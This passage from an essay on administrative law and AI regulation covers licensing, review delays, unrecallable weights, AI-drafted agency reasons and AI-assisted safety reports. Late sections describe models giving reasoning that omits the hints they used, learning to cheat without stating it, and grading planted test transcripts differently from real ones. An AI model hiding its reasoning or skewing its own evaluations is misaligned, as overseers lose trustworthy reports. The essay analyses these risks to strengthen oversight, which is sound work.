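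In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied that stricter approach to two California laws. One required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and the other required online businesses to assess whether their products could harm children and give the assessment to the state on request. The court found that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment. The ruling on child-safety assessments is more worrying for AI, because a duty to justify a release would require something close to a risk assessment.

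Legislators could reply that drug companies submit detailed safety arguments to the FDA and banks explain their risks to regulators. They could also confine the duty to facts, such as which tests the company ran, which options it considered, and who decided and when. A judge would probably accept that more readily than a required opinion on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But California's transparency law leaves out the justification, so a duty limited to facts would add little to it.

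Licensing avoids some of this difficulty, because the developer gives its reasons when it applies for permission. It raises the opposite objection, that the government is stopping speech before anyone hears it, which lawyers call prior restraint. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, although the main case they rely on, a 1990s dispute about encryption software, left no binding ruling. Even if the weights are protected, they expect courts to allow a licensing system with proper procedures. The Supreme Court set out such procedures in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films. It required the board to decide quickly and, to keep a film off the screen, to go to court itself and get a prompt ruling.

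### Secrecy, expertise and speed

Reasons that outsiders can check may contain trade secrets or help attackers. Courts and agencies regularly protect secrets by sealing documents and letting only named lawyers or experts read them. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government may have to pay a company whose trade secrets it discloses, but not if the company submitted the data knowing that the law allowed disclosure. A statute should therefore specify from the start what a regulator may publish. Even then, an outside critic, like Ralph Striker in the cement-kiln case, cannot recheck figures that only the regulator sees.

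Reviewers also know less than developers. Judges have to rely on spotting omissions and contradictions, but a regulator can hire specialists. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A repeatable test lets a second reviewer check the first, which matters because many qualified people have worked for the companies under review or socialise with their staff. Reviewers who are both expert and independent will be hard to find until more people outside the companies can do this work.

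The slowness of review may be the hardest obstacle. The FDA aims to finish an ordinary review of a new drug in ten months and a priority review in six, after a short initial check. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about five months after Fable 5, so even a priority review that began when Fable 5 was released would have ended after Fable 5.2 arrived. Mark and Scher warned that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Strict review by the courts could slow it further, a problem known as ossification.

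But most of that delay comes from writing general rules, and a regulator can decide an individual case much faster. Since 1976, US companies planning large mergers have had to notify the government and usually wait 30 days, during which officials can ask for more information. Most mergers then go ahead. A developer could file its reasons in the same way, and a reviewer who had followed the model through training would have little new material to read.

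### Releases that nobody can undo

A court can cancel a regulation completely, but cancelling an AI model's approval may change much less. As in Larkmoor's case, a developer that hosts its model can switch it off but cannot recover what users have already made with it.

Even that remedy would not work once a model's weights are published. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but others kept circulating. A judge could order a company to stop distributing a model and to pay for the harm, but could not retrieve the copies from thousands of private computers.

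The threat of having to pay might make developers more careful, but it is less effective when the possible harm exceeds what a company owns. The nonprofits' complaint cites Anthropic's November warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Courts can prevent irreversible harm by halting the disputed action while they decide. In *Overton Park* the Supreme Court stopped work on the Memphis motorway in December 1970, heard the case in January and ruled in March. The park was still intact when the Secretary of Transportation had to reconsider, and the road through it was never built. A court could issue a similar order before an AI release only if someone knew the release was coming and had a legal right to object. Advance notice may therefore matter more than a stronger remedy afterwards.

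Asking for a hold can also be expensive, because judges who grant a temporary injunction normally make the plaintiff promise to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. For a major model, that could mean covering tens of millions of dollars in lost sales, which few nonprofits could afford. A government regulator would not face this problem.

ARI's proposal would give officials an emergency power to order a developer to stop developing or using a model, or to recall one from service. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the order would also lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. As with film censorship in *Freedman*, the government has to go to court and cannot keep a restriction in force by delaying.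 Because 72 hours is little time to study a model that officials have never seen, ARI pairs the power with continuous examination.

Every hold also delays benefits. While Fable 5 was unavailable, its customers had to use other models, even those who had done nothing risky with it. Larkmoor expected to lose $95 million in sales by holding Lark 4 back for 60 days, which is about $48 million per 30 days. If the government held every comparable model for 30 days and found a serious problem in one out of 20, each discovery would have to prevent about $950 million in harm to make up for the lost sales. This estimate is rough, because some sales would only be delayed and users might lose far more than they would have paid.

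The calculation supports longer holds for models whose weights will be published than for models that a company hosts. A company can switch off a hosted model that proves harmful, so reviewing it before release prevents only the harm it would cause until then. Published weights can't be recalled, so a review beforehand prevents all the harm that would follow. The White House framework may do the opposite. According to Fortune, companies that publish their weights were unsure in August whether they could submit their models for review. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval.

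## What if an AI writes the reasons?

Courts can learn from an agency's reasons partly because good reasons take effort to write. An official who has to explain why a rule ignores airbags may discover that there is no explanation. The text also usually reflects how officials reached the decision. Both assumptions are less reliable when an AI model can draft a fluent justification for any choice within minutes.

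The FBI's copied text made judges suspicious in the Blackmon wiretap case. Boilerplate was a useful warning sign because writing something specific used to take work. A model could have written a new application that mentioned Blackmon's apartment and associates in every paragraph, without the FBI doing any more investigation.

Easier drafting also helps honest agencies. One paragraph of explanation might have saved the EPA's ozone plan, and a model reading the comments could have flagged the sentence that the challengers later used. But a reviewer can no longer assume that a thorough explanation means someone thought the decision through.

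### How US agencies have used AI

In summer 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team formerly led by Elon Musk, presented an AI tool called SweetREX to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The tool compares each section of a regulation with the statute that authorizes it and recommends what to delete. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of guides and slides released under freedom of information law, describes the procedure.

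HUD staff had to treat the tool's proposed deletions as "the default case". They could accept a deletion by selecting "AGREE", but had to write three or four sentences to keep a section the tool had marked for deletion. One sentence was enough to delete a section it had marked as required. Under *State Farm*, by contrast, an agency must explain why it is abandoning a rule.

One ground for deleting a regulation was that its costs to private parties appeared to outweigh its public benefits. But the slide on the model's inputs lists only legal texts. Unless staff supplied something more, the tool had no evidence for judging costs or benefits, however convincing its explanation sounded.

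The slides allowed ten hours for lawyers to analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments without AI, and 12 minutes with it, or about 0.007 seconds per comment. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* that this work often took weeks, even on rules the department wanted quickly. Rules can also take far longer to write than the slides assumed. Open Banker's *AI for Federal Rulemaking* describes a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule that took seven lawyers and economists over a year, though it accepts that a smaller team could write a repeal.

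SweetREX's effects are less clear. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, summarising a *Washington Post* report, said the tool was used on 1,083 HUD sections in under two weeks. But a person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that they do not show whether any HUD rule resulted, and HUD's public inventory of AI uses omits the tool.

The evidence about the consumer finance bureau is thinner. Goodwin and Salem wrote in *FAR from the APA*, a post on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s Notice & Comment blog, that DOGE had "reportedly" used SweetREX to write all of the bureau's deregulations. That claim rests on press reports, not on documents from the bureau. According to EPIC, a privacy group, campaigners opposing the bureau's changes to fair-lending rules raised a concern that it may be using AI, but did not claim that it was, and asked it to disclose any use.

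Other agencies have described their plans more openly. Undark (2026) reported that a Department of Transportation official wanted complete drafts ready for White House review within 30 days and expected Google's Gemini to produce a draft rule in 20 minutes. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the Treasury has a tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* noted that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to analyse public comments.

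One court has ruled on decisions that relied on AI-written reasons. In 2025 DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to say, in fewer than 120 characters, whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities related to diversity, equity and inclusion, Government Executive reported. The government then cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful and permanently blocked them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*.

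McMahon's opinion treated ChatGPT as the government's chosen instrument, so the government could not blame the tool. She found "not a scintilla of evidence" that the two staff members had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's rationales made sense. She ruled on constitutional grounds and on DOGE's lack of authority, so the case does not settle how much AI drafting is allowed under arbitrary-and-capricious review.

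### Must a person do the reasoning?

*Machine Rulemaking* (2025), an unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review*, examines rules based on predictive models. In one hypothetical, the FDA trains a model on reports of side effects, and the model predicts that oral drugs with a certain structure and ingredients will harm children. Nobody knows why, and past data do not confirm it, but the model has predicted well in the past, so the FDA requires extra testing of such drugs.

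The note concludes that an agency could probably satisfy a court by showing how it designed, trained and tested the model. These second-order reasons support trusting the method but don't explain the particular result. A carefully built model can still go wrong. Amazon trained a recruiting model mostly on men's CVs, found that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", and eventually scrapped it. Even if a statute lists three factors and the FDA supplies data on all of them, the model might give almost all the weight to two.

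In another of the note's examples, a model flags a type of securities lending as risky, and the Securities and Exchange Commission confirms the pattern from its own enforcement records. According to the note, this raises no special legal problem, because the commission has ordinary reasons that it can explain without the model. The difference between the two examples is also useful for AI drafting, where a model can suggest a reason as long as somebody then finds independent evidence for it.

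Others think the law already requires a person to be involved. Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that an official who rubber-stamps a model's output has not considered the comments or weighed the evidence as the APA requires. They also cite the D.C. Circuit's warning that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries could breach the duty to consider comments.

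A court that tried to set a minimum amount of human reading would have little law to guide it. Agency heads have never written most of their own rules, and Jones and Ünel observe in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that agencies already pay contractors to summarise comments. *Overton Park* also discourages judges from asking how carefully an official read the file.

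Ascher and Lewis make a stronger argument about method. Courts have long made agencies explain the assumptions behind their mathematical models and defend them when challenged. By extension, an agency that relies on a language model would have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output and why it trusts the results. This requires no new legal doctrine, and it would expose the 12-minute review without setting a minimum review time. They call their analysis provisional and accept that the scenario of pure rubber-stamping may prove unrealistic. The EPA, for example, insists that people supervise its AI comment sorting.

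In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese asked ChatGPT whether the EPA should tighten its ozone standard. It recommended lowering the limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion and gave plausible reasons. He argues that the EPA could not lawfully adopt that limit based on the answer alone. Officials would need a record of the health evidence and a comparison with other limits, including the current one.

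Coglianese thinks that if an agency can show that an AI tool performs a repeated task better than people do, refusing to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary. But the EPA basically sets one national standard per pollutant, so nobody can count how often a model gets such standards right. A model's confidence is no guide either. Gemini reported the result of a 2026 college football game before the game began, and although it named the right winner, its answer could not have rested on any evidence of the result.

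Coglianese was describing a chatbot that answers from patterns in existing text. An AI agent can now find studies, run a cost model and compare several limits, which is much closer to what courts expect. By his reasoning, that work could support a rule if officials checked it and the EPA put it in the record.

### Does a model's explanation match how it reached its answer?

When an official asks a model why it recommended something, the model's explanation may have little to do with the actual cause. In 2025, researchers tested this by putting hints in exam questions. Models often changed their answers to match a hint, then gave reasoning that did not mention it. In related experiments, some models answered "yes" both when asked whether X was larger than Y and when asked whether Y was larger than X, and gave a coherent argument for each answer. The strongest reasoning models contradicted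 themselves this way much less often.

An AI's written reasoning is more reliable evidence of how it reached an answer when the task is too hard to solve without working through the steps, because the model then depends on the text. Developers can make this evidence less reliable through training. When researchers penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing the intention down.

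People also give mistaken accounts of their own motives. Courts therefore compare an official's explanation with emails and memos, which is how challengers to the census question exposed a pretext. AI drafting can leave a better record than human thought does, because the system can store every prompt and draft. If an official's first prompt was "write reasons for cancelling this rule", a court could see that the choice came before the reasons. These logs help only if the agency keeps them and has to produce them.

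### Safety reports that a model helps to write

AI developers face a more serious version of this problem, because the model that helps with a safety report may also be its subject. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the model's own evaluation software and analyse the results. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it.

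A model with no hidden aims can still distort a report by introducing errors into the test results. Suppose Larkmoor had used Lark 4 to grade its 300 jailbreak attempts, and Lark 4 missed half of the working attack code. The 1% upper bound would then apply only to successes the grader would notice, so the true rate could be 2%. For vetted access, the bound would double from 10 successes a day to 20. Readers could not detect this error even from a well-written report.

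Larkmoor could test its grader by slipping in 60 transcripts that experts know contain working code. If Lark 4 flagged all 60, the rule of three would put its miss rate at no more than about 5%, and the 1% bound would hardly change. Lark 4 could still recognise the planted transcripts and grade the rest differently, so a different model or a person should grade a sample too. Staff can read 300 transcripts, but not the 300,000 that Larkmoor would need to justify a full release.

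A developer has one advantage over an agency that buys AI, which is access to information about how the model was trained. Goodwin and Salem explain that federal agencies usually buy commercial models under rules that give them little power to demand this information, so they cannot tell which improper factors a model may have absorbed. Larkmoor trained Lark 4 and can check for such factors, but a regulator reviewing its report can do so only if the law gives it access.

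### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to disclose the use of AI. The Administrative Conference has suggested that transparency could make AI-based decisions easier to review, as Public Citizen notes. The APA may not require agencies to disclose every use, but an agency would probably have to answer questions about its use of AI raised in comments, according to another contribution to Notice & Comment.

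The statement "we used AI" will soon be true of almost every long document, so it will tell readers little on its own. Readers need to know which steps the model performed, what evidence and instructions it received, and what people changed afterwards. Agencies may resist disclosing this. One SweetREX slide refers to more than 8,000 words of prompts, but the released copy is marked with an exemption that protects internal deliberations. A developer could fairly withhold prompts that would help attackers, but not an instruction telling its drafting model to argue for deployment.

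Another remedy is to name a person who can defend the reasons under questioning. This worked in the humanities case, where DOGE staff admitted in depositions that they had used ChatGPT to find grants to cancel. *Overton Park* protects officials who recorded their findings from questioning, which makes less sense when a model wrote the record, because the record is then weaker evidence of the officials' thinking. A legislature could limit the protection to officials who certify that they checked the findings themselves.

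The same model could coach the person who has to answer, so a good examiner would change the facts and ask what follows, as in Barrett and colleagues' method. Questioning also takes time, which limits how many decisions one person can honestly defend. Someone who approved 1,083 regulatory sections in two weeks would have averaged more than 100 per working day.

The most robust remedy is to check the evidence instead of the prose, because this works no matter who wrote the explanation. Ralph Striker recalculated the dust from a cement kiln and did not need to know who had drafted the EPA's rule. A reviewer of an AI release could regrade a random sample of transcripts, rerun some of the tests and confirm that each cited result exists. An AI model, preferably from another developer, can do much of this checking.

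A reviewer can also ask a model to write the best case for the opposite decision from the same file. If both versions are equally persuasive, the quality of the writing doesn't favor either decision, and the reviewer should look for a fact that does. Larkmoor's limit of 100 successful jailbreaks a day can provide one, because the company set it before testing and 100,000 a day would exceed it however the reasons were written.

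However, evidence cannot show whether 100 was the right limit, because that depends on how much harm to other people the company is willing to risk. A model can write equally fluent arguments for a limit of 10 or 1,000, so a reviewer has to rely on the person who chose the number, and on whether they can defend it to someone who would bear the risk.
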